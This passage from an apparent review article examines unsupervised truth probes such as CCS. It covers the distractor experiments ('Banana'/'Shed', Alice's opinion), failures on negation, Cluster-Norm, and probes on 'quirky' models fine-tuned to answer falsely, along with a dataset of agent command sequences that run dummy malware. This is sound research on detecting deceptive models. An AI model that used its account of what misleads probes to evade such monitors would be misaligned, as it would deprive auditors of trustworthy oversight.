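The second line holds because either $h$ or $1 - h$ is always 0. The loss is zero, the lowest possible value, and the probe answers "Yes" to exactly the questions that have the property. With the animal property, it correctly answers "Yes" to "Are cats mammals?" and "No" to "Is Paris in Spain?". It also wrongly answers "Yes" to "Are cats reptiles?", and its loss is still zero. A perfect truth probe is the special case in which $h$ is 1 exactly when the correct answer is "Yes".

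Real probes never reach scores of exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem that covers scores in between. It shows that, under a symmetric version of the loss, for any probe and any chosen set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers and has exactly the same loss. The new probe keeps the original's two scores wherever the original already gives the chosen answer, and otherwise replaces each score by 1 minus that score. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No", and both pairs have a loss of 0.02. The theorem allows each answer to change separately, whereas reversing a probe's sign changes all its answers at once.

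Neither theorem shows that a linear probe can compute such scores from a model's activations, or that training would find them. A linear probe with more weights than training texts can fit almost any set of answers to the training questions, so requiring the probe to be linear often rules out few sets of answers there. But CCS probes often generalize to new questions, which a probe fitted to arbitrary answers would not do.

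The theorems therefore don't refute Burns's premise, which concerns the features that models represent rather than every function that someone could write down. But they show that a low loss alone is no reason to think that a probe has found truth. In a post accompanying the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues conclude that any success of CCS must come from its inductive biases, meaning whatever makes training favour one solution over another with the same loss. They also place the burden of proof on anyone who expects a linear probe to find knowledge rather than something else.

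### Four changes to the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary prompts with altered ones to see what unsupervised probes find in practice. They used Chinchilla, T5 and a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. They trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points and reported all the results, not just the run with the lowest loss.

The crudest change was to add a random word after the answer. The word was "Banana" for half of the film reviews and "Shed" for the other half, and both prompts in each contrast pair ended in the same word.

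In another version, the prompt introduced a character named Alice as an expert and added, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." It then gave her opinion of the review, randomly chosen to be positive or negative, and ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

A third experiment left Alice's opinion implicit. The task was to choose the topic of a text from two options, and the prompt included examples answered by Alice. In the altered version, she answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Half of the test questions were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues chose each probe's sign using only the other half, so that the choice could not make wrong answers about companies count as correct.

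Finally, they varied the prompt for TruthfulQA without adding a distraction. One version told the reader to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. Another presented these as instructions given to a Professor Smith.

| Change | CCS on Chinchilla | PCA and k-means on Chinchilla | Instruction-tuned T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed" | Many runs detect the added word perfectly | Detect the added word | More resistant, but some CCS runs detect the word |
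| Alice's stated opinion | Predicts her opinion | Predict her opinion | Similar, but only after she repeats her opinion |
| Alice's implied opinion | Almost half of the runs give her wrong answers about companies | Mostly give the correct topic | Gives the correct topic |
| Literal reading of TruthfulQA | More accurate | More accurate, by a wider margin | Little systematic difference |

With the random words added, accuracy on the reviews themselves fell to 50%. Supervised probes still did well, which suggests that the activations still contained the right answer, although Farquhar and colleagues report these probes' accuracy only on the questions used to train them. When the question was instead about the topic of a text, the right answer was more prominent in Chinchilla's activations than the added word, and the PCA probe and k-means still found it. These results fit the view that unsupervised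 probes find whatever is most prominent, which is sometimes the right answer.

### How a probe can detect "Banana"

It is odd that CCS could find the added word at all. Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that simply detected "Banana" would give them equal scores and have a high consistency loss. A commenter raised this under the post, and the DeepMind team replied that the probe detects a combination of the added word and the answer. To see how this works, code each word as +1 or −1 and multiply:

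| Text ends in | Answer word | Added word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "positive. Banana" | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| "negative. Banana" | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| "positive. Shed" | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| "negative. Shed" | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The product, like truth, has opposite values in the two halves of every pair. It also averages zero over all the "positive" texts and over all the "negative" ones, so centring leaves it unchanged. Stronger centring would not solve the problem. Truth is itself such a product, because a text is true when its answer word matches the right answer, so removing all such products would remove truth too.

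No weighted sum of the answer word and the added word equals their product, so a linear probe can detect the product only if the model represents it along a separate direction. The team said they had seen this in plots they left out of the paper. The commenter had plotted many sets of true and false statements without noticing anything similar, and thought it would be shocking if models represented products of features in general. The team did not claim that they do, but speculated that such products are especially useful after a "Yes" or "No", where the model may need one to represent whether the answer is true. It remains unclear how many other products models represent, and the number of rivals to truth depends partly on this.

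### Alice's opinion or two matching words?

The same reasoning applies to the experiment with Alice's stated opinion. If Alice thinks the review is positive and the text ends with "I think it is positive", the two verdicts match. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their results are equally compatible with a probe that only detects whether the two words are the same. If so, this is another version of the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment and provides no evidence that the probe found a character's beliefs.

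The company experiment avoids this problem because Alice says nothing about the test question before her answer. But the effect appeared only with CCS on Chinchilla. On the original T5, CCS mostly separated companies from everything else, whether or not Alice was avoiding the word. On the instruction-tuned version, the probes gave the correct topic with both prompts.

The wording of the company prompt is also a problem. Each test text ends with a sentence such as "Alice says 'Choice 1'", and the prompt has just stated that she will again avoid saying "Company". If Choice 1 is "Company", then "Alice says 'Choice 2'" is true. A probe that tracked whether the final sentence was true would give the same answers as one that tracked Alice's opinion. The probe would still mislead an auditor who wanted to know the topic, but the cause might be an ambiguous question.

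Farquhar and colleagues also looked for the beliefs of characters the prompt did not introduce. They built a set of statements in which mistaken beliefs went together with a political stance, to see whether CCS would find that stance. The probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. They suggest several possible reasons, including a bug, a model too weak to notice the pattern, and the hypothesis being wrong.

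### How much should wording matter?

The TruthfulQA experiment comes closest to ordinary use, because a researcher could reasonably have chosen any of the three prompts. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a probe for knowledge should not depend on whether the prompt asks for a literal reading. But an instruction to avoid common myths is relevant to a dataset about common myths, and TruthfulQA had reported that the professor prompt improved the answers models wrote. The prompt may have changed how Chinchilla evaluated the questions, in which case the probe should have changed too. An auditor would still have to choose a prompt without knowing which one gives the most accurate probe.

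Noël measured how much wording changes a probe's direction, using probes for whether a model registers that it is being evaluated. Two directions built with the same wording from separate halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different wordings, the similarity was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. These were not truth probes, so the result may not carry over directly to CCS, and probes with very different directions can still give nearly the same answers. Still, the result suggests that a direction found with one prompt should not be called the model's truth direction until someone has tried other prompts.

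### Probes that detect "not"

A sentence and its negation are the most natural contrast pair, but probes tested on such pairs produced one of the clearest failures. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested probes on Meta's LLaMA 30B using simple statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

They began with supervised probes based on earlier work by Azaria and Mitchell. Depending on the layer, probes trained on other subjects were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% accurate on the negated versions. A probe that ignored the word "not" entirely would have scored about 18%, so these probes took some account of it, but too little. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to between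 53% and 60%. Labels had not prevented the probes from learning something that merely went along with truth in the training data. (*Truth is Universal*, a later work that cites this failure, reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.)

They then trained CCS on pairs of statements with and without "not". The loss was far below 0.20, the best that a constant score can achieve, but accuracy was close to guessing:

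| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average score without "not" | Average score with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

About half of each kind of statement was true, so a truth probe should have averaged about 0.5 in each of the last two columns. But at two of the layers, the probe scored almost every sentence without "not" near 1 and almost every sentence with "not" near 0. This is the theorem's zero-loss probe with $h = 1$ for every question. At the remaining layer, the probe reached a low loss in some other way and was no better at identifying truth.

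Levinstein and Herrmann applied centring, which should have removed the effect of "not". Huben had described how a feature that tracks "not" could survive it. Suppose a model's activations include a number that is +1 for 99 of 100 sentences without "not" and −1 for the remaining one. The average is 0.98, so after centring the 99 sentences are at +0.02 and the exception is at −1.98. If sentences with "not" are a mirror image of this, nearly all end up at −0.02. The gap is tiny, but a probe with large enough weights can turn +0.02 into a score near 1 and −0.02 into a score near 0. When Huben raised this by email, Burns replied that in practice the method seemed to work rather than find features of this kind. That was a fair description of the 2022 datasets, but it didn't hold for Levinstein and Herrmann's sentences.

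The probes in the table were small neural networks, which may have been able to undo the centring more easily than linear probes, although Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes with a variety of methods. CCS worked well on the pairs of opposite statements that Marks and Tegmark used, so it does not always fail on simple statements, and negation does not always prevent it from working. However, a low loss did not distinguish the failures from the successes.

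### Would stricter logic help?

Levinstein and Herrmann also give a conceptual argument that consistency can't isolate truth. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$ of statements,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". If $P$ is "commonly believed", the first term is the probability that $x$ is true and commonly believed, and the second is the probability that $x$ is false or not commonly believed. These probabilities always add to 1, as the scores in CCS should, so a probe could satisfy the consistency condition by tracking "true and commonly believed" instead of truth.

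The equation is correct, but this example threatens CCS less than it seems to. Suppose $x$ is an obscure truth. It is not commonly believed, so a probe for "true and commonly believed" would give it 0. The probe would also give 0 to the negation of $x$, which is false, so the pair would have a consistency loss of 1. To avoid this, the probe would have to score negated statements by a different rule, whether the original statement is "false or not commonly believed". It could do so only if the activations distinguished negated statements from the originals, as they did for LLaMA. Otherwise, CCS would penalise this probe as long as the training questions included enough obscure truths.

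Levinstein and Herrmann's other example, "most people believe $x$", is harder to rule out. On any question where most people hold one view or the other, exactly one statement in the contrast pair states what the majority believes, so this feature is as consistent as truth.

Further logical conditions could sometimes exclude majority belief as a rival to truth. Suppose one person believes both $A$ and $B$, a second believes only $A$, and a third believes only $B$. A majority believes $A$, and a majority believes $B$, but only one person in three believes "$A$ and $B$". A probe for majority belief would therefore break the rules for "and", which a probe for truth would follow. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that checking all the axioms of probability would rule out some properties, but say it would not come close to isolating truth. One careful person's beliefs, for example, could satisfy every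 rule of logic and still be wrong about some facts.

A commenter on Burns's post was more hopeful. The commenter argued that if a model represents truth as simply as a linear direction, answers calculated to look true should be much more complicated to extract, and that stricter consistency checks could easily rule out anything less sophisticated. This argument depends on the alternatives being harder to extract than truth, which Farquhar and colleagues doubt.

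### Simulated characters

Text on the internet comes from people with many different beliefs, so representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe can help a model predict that text. Farquhar and colleagues expect these representations to resemble the model's representation of its own knowledge, and therefore to satisfy the same consistency conditions. New conditions might rule out the distinction between "Banana" and "Shed", but the beliefs of a consistent character would still satisfy them.

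A very capable model might also represent characters that aren't human, such as another very capable AI, or an agent almost identical to itself that is wrong only about the point in question. Farquhar and colleagues think this last case is less strange than it sounds, since imagining what would follow if one were wrong is a useful way to reason. Such characters are a serious problem for Burns's idea of using questions that no human can answer, because a simulated AI could be as confident about them as the model itself. They also weaken the argument that ten facts are enough to choose among 1,024 candidates. Each fact has to separate some candidates from others, and no checkable question separates two that differ only on the point the auditor cannot check.

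The experiments support this argument less than the paper's summary suggests. Burns had expected a model to represent a particular person's view if the prompt asked for it, and Alice was in the prompt. Only the political experiment looked for characters the prompt hadn't mentioned, and it found none. Burns and the DeepMind team disagree about whether a model consistently represents many viewpoints without being prompted to, and these results don't settle that question.

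In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models adopt personas whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight lie-detection probes they tested failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came under the same persona prompt. This shows that role-play is a problem for more than CCS. The failures alone don't establish that the probes found the persona's beliefs, because a probe can fail for other reasons.

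Some models may also have no knowledge of their own to find. A commenter under the DeepMind post argued that a model trained only to predict human text, such as Chinchilla, represents only human views. The closest thing to its own knowledge would be a kind of average of those views, before the model adjusts for who is speaking. Further training to act as one consistent, honest assistant might create something more distinct. The instruction-tuned T5 was harder to distract, which fits this suggestion, but this is one model, and there could be other reasons.

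### Are the distractions too artificial?

Farquhar and colleagues accept that nobody auditing a model would add "Banana" to half the questions, but they point out that real data can contain patterns that nobody notices, such as whether a question begins with "What" or "Why". The auditor's description of the subject might also contain a misconception, and the probe might find that instead of the truth.

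Both points are reasonable, but they show only that such a failure is possible. The experiments don't measure how often ordinary data contain a distraction more prominent than the right answer. CCS averaged 71% accuracy on the 2022 datasets, so the right answer must often have been prominent enough to find. An auditor can't assume the same for a new set of questions, because a probe that had found something else could have just as low a loss.

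### How confident are the critics?

The DeepMind team polled five of the paper's six authors, who were more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to be directly helpful for implementing alignment strategies. They were 70% confident that unsupervised methods based on consistency won't be directly helpful in general. Although the political experiment failed, most were still 90% to 95% confident that CCS can discover the beliefs of other entities, and one was 75% confident.

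In the comments under his post, Burns put the probability at 75% to 80% that future models will represent whether a statement is true in much the same way as current models represent truth-like features, or that developers could easily make them do so. This is compatible with the DeepMind figures, because a model could represent truth in a simple way even if no unsupervised method could distinguish that representation from competing ones.

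Farquhar and colleagues say they would change their minds if someone showed that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it simulates, devised a loss whose logic gives a strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge, or found an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a method has recovered. They see the last as a central disagreement with Burns and colleagues, because on most datasets a simulated person who knew the right answers would produce the same results as the model's own knowledge.

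## Does prompting fail where the probes fail, and can either be repaired?

Prompting and probes can both fail when something in the text is more prominent than the right answer. The experiments with Alice and with "Banana" and "Shed" showed this for probes. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues compared prompting and probes on texts with similar distractions, on unbalanced training data, and on questions with no right answer. No method did reliably well on any of the three, and the repairs proposed so far work only in some cases.

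### The methods and where they start

Canavan and colleagues used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which were trained only to predict text. A claim's prompting score is the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". Its probe score is the position of the "True" half of the contrast pair along the probe's direction minus that of the "False" half.

| Method | What it learns from |
|---|---|
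| Zero-shot prompting | Nothing |
| Few-shot prompting, random labels | Example questions with random answers |
| Bootstrapped few-shot | The model's own earlier predictions |
| Few-shot prompting, correct labels (ceiling) | Correct answers to the task |
| Random probe | Nothing |
| CCS and PCA probes | Unlabelled contrast pairs |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Labelled comparisons of two numbers |
| CCS with easy examples | Unlabelled pairs and labelled number comparisons |
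| Ensembles of random or PCA probes | Unlabelled questions, sometimes with labelled number comparisons |
| Supervised probe (ceiling) | Correct answers to the task |

Canavan and colleagues plot the starting scores on unmodified GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, but do not give the numbers. Earlier results for the 8-billion-parameter model suggest that CCS and good few-shot prompting start with similar scores. CCS had scored 67%, and Shrivastava and colleagues had measured 61% to 68% for few-shot prompting, depending on the labels.

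### A professor's opinion, punctuation and politics

The tests with distractions paired each GSM8K question with one right and one wrong solution. The prompt contained both solutions and the claim that the first was more correct than the second, and each method had to judge this claim. In one version, the prompt also included a statement that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and rewriting one in the past or future tense usually lowered it by less than 2.

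Guessing scores 50%, so a loss of 10 points would take a method that started at 61% almost to chance. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion causes the largest loss because it is the most prominent of the three features. But a professor's answer, unlike an exclamation mark, is also normally evidence about the right answer. If a model can't tell which solution is right, favouring the professor's is reasonable, even though the professor's opinion is a poor guide here. Part of the loss may therefore not come from confusing agreement with truth.

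The other two tests used distractions that were already in the data. LIAR is a collection of political statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. Each statement has labels for factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched leaning better than correctness, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers still matched leaning better for every method except the ensembles of PCA probes.

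Comments from news sites gave a similar result. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched its toxicity at least as well as its explicitness. The exception this time was bootstrapped few-shot prompting. The PCA ensembles had resisted the political distraction but not this one.

### Does it help to name the property?

These results show that distraction affects prompting as well as probes. Prompting still seems to have an advantage, because a questioner can name the property they want in a prompt but not in the CCS loss.

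The results on political statements count against this advantage. The model was asked outright about factual correctness, but its answers still followed political leaning. The probes' contrast pairs contained the same instruction, since they consisted of the same prompt with "True" or "False" added. An instruction can therefore reach an unsupervised probe through the text, as it did for Zou and colleagues, who read activations at the word "truthfulness", but here it didn't have enough effect on either kind of method.

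A weaker version of the claim still holds. Naming the property did work for bootstrapped prompting on the sexually explicit comments. The prompts were also short, and the models had no training in following instructions. The tests didn't include instructions to ignore a statement's politics, a definition of "factually correct", or a chance to reason before answering, all of which a questioner could add. More wording can't help if the model doesn't know whether a statement is true, which seems likely for a model with 8 billion parameters on some political claims. And without correct answers to score against, the questioner couldn't measure which wording had worked.

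### When nearly every answer is the same

An auditor looking for rare misconduct will have mostly harmless examples to learn from. This should be a problem for CCS, because when nearly every right answer is the same, centring can remove the signal for truth along with the signal for the answer word.

Canavan and colleagues tested this by varying the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training data from 0% to 100%. When all the solutions were correct, CCS and the PCA probe did much worse than on balanced data, as expected. But when all of them were wrong, both did at least as well as on balanced data, which surprised the researchers.

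One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that the model represents some wrong solutions as more wrong than others. Suppose that, for texts ending in "True", the value along the truth direction is −1.5 for a blatant error and −0.5 for a subtle one. The average is −1, so centring leaves −0.5 for the blatant error and +0.5 for the subtle one. The texts ending in "False" give the reverse, so the two halves of each pair still have opposite values. If the model represents every correct solution as equally true, centring reduces all their values to zero and leaves no difference for the probe to find.

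The scoring also favours the probes here. These tests use AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random true claim above a random false one. If two true claims score 3 and 1 and two false claims score 2 and 0, three of the four true-false pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Centring with averages from an unbalanced training set shifts every new score by the same amount, which preserves their order and so does not change a given probe's AUROC. But a yes-or-no answer requires a threshold. If 99% of the training claims are true, centring puts the average true claim only just above zero, and a threshold at zero may reject many true claims.

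A more realistic test used sequences of ten commands that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had run on a computer. In the malicious sequences, it downloaded and ran a dummy malware file while supposedly doing an ordinary task. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the larger Llama model. The imbalance can't affect this probe, because it learns only from number comparisons. But on the smaller model it reached just 0.67, although CCS could reach 0.75 there when half the training sequences were safe.

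Remarkably, a probe trained on statements about which number is larger could pick out malicious commands, and it did clearly better than zero-shot prompting of the same model. I would not read too much into that gap, because the prompt used a chat layout, which is unfamiliar to models without chat training, and this may have lowered the performance of prompting more than that of the probe.

### Questions without an answer

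Some questions have no right answer, and a good method should be unsure about them. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as views on how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Correct solutions should score high, wrong ones low and opinions somewhere in between. Besides the AUROC on the mathematics, they measured relative confidence:

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

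Here $G$ stands for the scores on GSM8K, $P$ for the scores on the political opinions, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ for their averages. The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two. In these examples, half the mathematics scores are +2 and half are −2:

| Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 1 |
| Half +1, half −1 | 0.8 |
| Half +2, half −2 | 0.5 |
| All 6 | 0.18 |

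Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics, but none except the ceilings reached a relative confidence of 0.6. If the two averages are equal, a value of 0.6 means the political scores are still about 82% as spread out as the mathematics scores.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS learned to separate mathematics from politics, which resembles the last row of the table. *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues' summary of the same work, reports that bootstrapped prompting did well on the mathematics but treated the opinions as facts and ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. They acknowledge that mixing such different kinds of text is artificial. The mixing probably made the CCS failure more likely.

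An obvious way to try to repair prompting here is to offer "indeterminate" as a third answer. Canavan and colleagues did this only for the few-shot ceiling, where the examples had correct labels. CCS has no such option, and its confidence term penalises uncertain scores even if the question has no answer.

### Removing the distraction before training

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, proposed a repair for distracting features that changes only how the researcher centres the activations:

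1. Record the activations of both halves of every contrast pair.
2. Average the two halves of each pair. This cancels whatever is opposite in the halves, including the answer word and truth, and keeps what they share, such as an added "Banana".
3. Sort the averages into clusters with an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
4. Within each cluster, centre and rescale the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately.
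5. Train CCS or a PCA probe on the result.

The probes that detected "Banana" were tracking the product of the answer word and the added word. Within a cluster where every text ends in "Banana", this product depends only on the answer word, so it is the same for all the "positive" texts and centring removes it. Truth still varies within the cluster, so it remains after centring.

The clusters could line up with the right answers. The two halves of a pair share the same film review, so the clustering could group reviews by whether they are positive. If one cluster contained only positive reviews, every text in it ending in "positive" would be true, and centring would remove the information about truth as well. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the averages containing no information related to knowledge, and say this seems to hold in practice.

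They tested the method on Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives accuracies in percent, first with ordinary centring and then with cluster normalisation.

| Test | CCS | PCA probe | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with random words added | 53 → 77 | 51 → 81 | 94 |
| Film reviews with Alice's opinion | 56 → 77 | 68 → 69 | 85 |
| True and false claims, plain prompt | 66 → 65 | 66 → 66 | 81 |
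| True and false claims, literal reading | 73 → 74 | 79 → 79 | 81 |
| True and false claims, Professor Smith | 76 → 76 | 79 → 79 | 81 |

Cluster normalisation helped a great deal with the random words, but it did not reduce sensitivity to the prompt. Laurito and colleagues conclude that the prompt changes the quality of the knowledge. But the supervised probe scored 81% with all three prompts, so the information was apparently there each time, and the plain prompt may only have made it less prominent.

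These experiments also suggest that distraction is less consistent than the original results implied. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, most CCS probes on Mistral-7B scored close to 50% on the reviews, but only a few of them predicted her opinion. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect of her implied opinion about companies on any of the three models they tried.

Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve either CCS or the PCA probe when Canavan and colleagues applied it to the mathematics problems with a professor's opinion. A likely reason is that the method works only when the distraction forms clusters. A random word at the end of a text does this easily, but in a mathematics problem the averages may differ more by subject matter than by which solution the professor supports.

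### Checking what else a probe could have found

Schouten and Bloem's reformulation of CCS offers a way to detect competing features. It yields a list of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the two halves of each pair vary in opposition along it. If the first eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the pairs probably differ in one main respect, but if several are similar in size, several features are competing. The eigenvalues were more even on exactly those datasets where CCS gave different results from run to run.

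This can help on COPA, a set of questions about the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The top direction was no better than guessing. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores and found that this direction tracked whether an answer described something good or bad. For "A man cut in front of me in the long line", the answers "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him" were at opposite ends. The second direction was 70% accurate, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs, which reached 68%.

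Reading the examples required no labels, so an auditor could do the same and discard a direction that plainly tracks sentiment. But the next direction could only be confirmed to track truth by using labels. The warning sign can also fail, because a distraction much more prominent than truth would produce one large number and look like a success.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, developed another check, Polarity-Aware CCS. They pair a harmless statement with a harmful opposite, add "Yes" and "No" to each, and train an ordinary CCS probe. One of their two measures, polar consistency, compares the score for agreeing with one statement with the score for rejecting the other, which should be about equal. The other is the contradiction index:

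$$CI = p(x^+)\,p(\bar{x}^+) + p(x^-)\,p(\bar{x}^-)$$

Here $x$ is the harmless statement, $\bar{x}$ is the harmful one, and the signs mark the "Yes" and "No" versions. If the probe gives "Yes" a score of 0.92 after the harmless statement and 0.14 after the harmful one, with complementary scores for "No", the index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86, or about 0.20. If the "Yes" scores are instead 0.85 and 0.88, meaning the probe accepts both statements, the index is about 0.77.

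Across the larger of the 16 models Sadiekh and colleagues tested, replacing "not" with the meaningless "ttt" changed the index by 0.32 on average, while switching between two ways of phrasing the opposites changed it by only 0.07. The probes were therefore responding to the negation and not just to an extra word. But the researchers say they aim to evaluate a probe's consistency, not to improve its performance. The index also cannot identify truth. A probe that accepted every harmful statement and rejected every harmless one, or one that tracked how polite the statements were, would score just as well.

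### Ensembles and easy examples

Canavan and colleagues hoped that if the most prominent feature is the wrong one, another direction might still be right. Their ensembles combine the scores of 128 or 256 probes, which are either random or successive PCA directions. One version, which needs no labels, adds the probes one at a time and reverses any that agree with the existing ensemble on half of the examples or fewer. This keeps the probes from cancelling each other out, but if most of them track the same distracting feature, the ensemble will too.

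The other version gives more weight to probes with a higher AUROC on the labelled number comparisons. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. Canavan and colleagues also trained a single probe on the CCS loss and the labelled comparisons together.

Labelled easy examples are the closest a probe's training can get to an instruction, because they show what "true" means. Trained on them, the easy-to-hard probe did well on malicious commands with the larger model, but on the political statements it followed political leaning, as the other probes did. The combined methods sometimes beat the older ones, but not reliably. Number comparisons contain no politics, so a direction that partly tracks political leaning can classify them as easily as one that doesn't.

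### Why a failure could go unnoticed

Canavan and colleagues could see all these failures because they had correct answers to their test questions. Their example of a real application is detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody has correct answers there, so a method could fail without any sign until the consequences appeared.

The remaining signals are poor substitutes. CCS can reach a low loss after finding the wrong feature, and confidence can be high on a question that has no answer. Agreement between a probe and a prompt can also mislead. Nearly all the methods leaned the same way on the political statements, so an auditor who used prompting to check a probe could have mistaken a shared error for confirmation. Trying a method first on questions with known answers helps only if those questions contain the same distractions, which is why Canavan and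 colleagues recommend tests that include them.

An auditor can run some checks without knowing the correct answers. For example, the auditor could switch the professor's support from one solution to the other and see whether the method's verdict switches too. If it does, the verdict depends on the professor's support on that question. But this works only for features that the auditor has thought of and can change. It would be hard, for example, to reverse the political leaning of a statement without also changing what it claims.

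## Do probes recover the truth from models that have been made to answer falsely?

Probes should have their clearest advantage over questioning when a model has learned to give answers it could recognise as wrong. The misleading prefix in the 2022 experiments did not reliably create this situation. Researchers have since trained models to make mistakes or keep secrets, and studied models that their developers trained to censor. Supervised probes recover much of the truth from models trained to make mistakes, and unsupervised probes recover less. But where researchers compared questioning with methods that read activations, the best questioning did at least as well.

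### Alice is right and Bob is wrong

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models, meaning that they trained existing models further on a smaller set of examples. Each quirky model learned to answer yes-or-no questions correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice, and to make a systematic mistake if it contained the name Bob. (This Alice has nothing to do with the one in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues.)

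Bob's mistakes follow rules that are meant to be somewhat plausible. For example, he accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so for 14 + 25 he accepts 49 and rejects 39. He calls a product review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models separately on each of 12 such datasets, which gave 96 quirky models. The largest had 12 billion parameters.

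Mallen and colleagues trained the probes only on prompts with Alice's name, then tested them on prompts with Bob's. In the most demanding version, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Depending on the dataset, "hard" meant larger numbers, less populous cities, less widely read books or questions that were difficult for other language models. This imitates the situation of an auditor who can check simple answers but needs help with difficult ones.

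Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between truthful and untruthful prompts each probe closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the score against the truth of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers. The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. On the hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling averaged 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

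| Probe | Alice to Bob, all questions | Easy Alice to hard Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, contrast pairs, logistic regression | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Supervised, contrast pairs, difference in means | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Supervised, question only, logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Supervised, question only, difference in means | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Supervised, question only, linear discriminant analysis | 0.73 | 0.60 |
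| CCS | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| PCA probe | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| CCS, trained on all the data | – | 0.15 |
| PCA probe, trained on all the data | – | 0.36 |

Almost all of the information about the truth was still present in Bob's prompts, since a probe trained on correct answers to Bob's questions recovered 98% of the gap. The losses in the table therefore come mostly from how hard it is to find the right direction without correct answers to train on.

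### Why more data made the unsupervised probes worse

The last two rows of the table matter most here because CCS was originally meant to learn from the difficult questions themselves, including those that the model answers falsely. Mallen and colleagues therefore also trained CCS and the PCA probe on all the examples, with both names. They used correct answers to choose the sign, but the probes still did much worse than when trained only on Alice's easy questions. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised".

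They don't establish why this happens, but the critics' argument about prominent features suggests an explanation. Once the data contain both names, a feature such as "this is the answer the named person would give" is as logically consistent as truth. The two features match on Alice's questions but differ on Bob's. Fine-tuning also strongly encourages the model to represent the named person's answer, since it has to output that answer. When every training prompt names Alice, the probe can fit both features at once.

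In the later layers, supervised probes sometimes learned to predict what the model would say, so they repeated Bob's mistakes. The unsupervised probes, CCS and the PCA probe, rarely did this. Their performance on Alice's easy questions also predicted their performance on Bob's hard ones well, whereas supervised probes with similar scores on Alice's questions could perform very differently on Bob's. An auditor could therefore put more trust in a CCS probe than in a supervised probe when both worked well on questions with known answers, although fewer CCS probes worked well on them.

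Mallen and colleagues avoided most of the problem with supervised probes by choosing an early layer. They took the first layer where the probe's AUROC on its training task rose above 0.5 by at least 95% as much as the best layer's did. If the best layer scored 0.90, for example, they would take the first layer that scored at least 0.88. This rule requires labels only for the probe's training questions.

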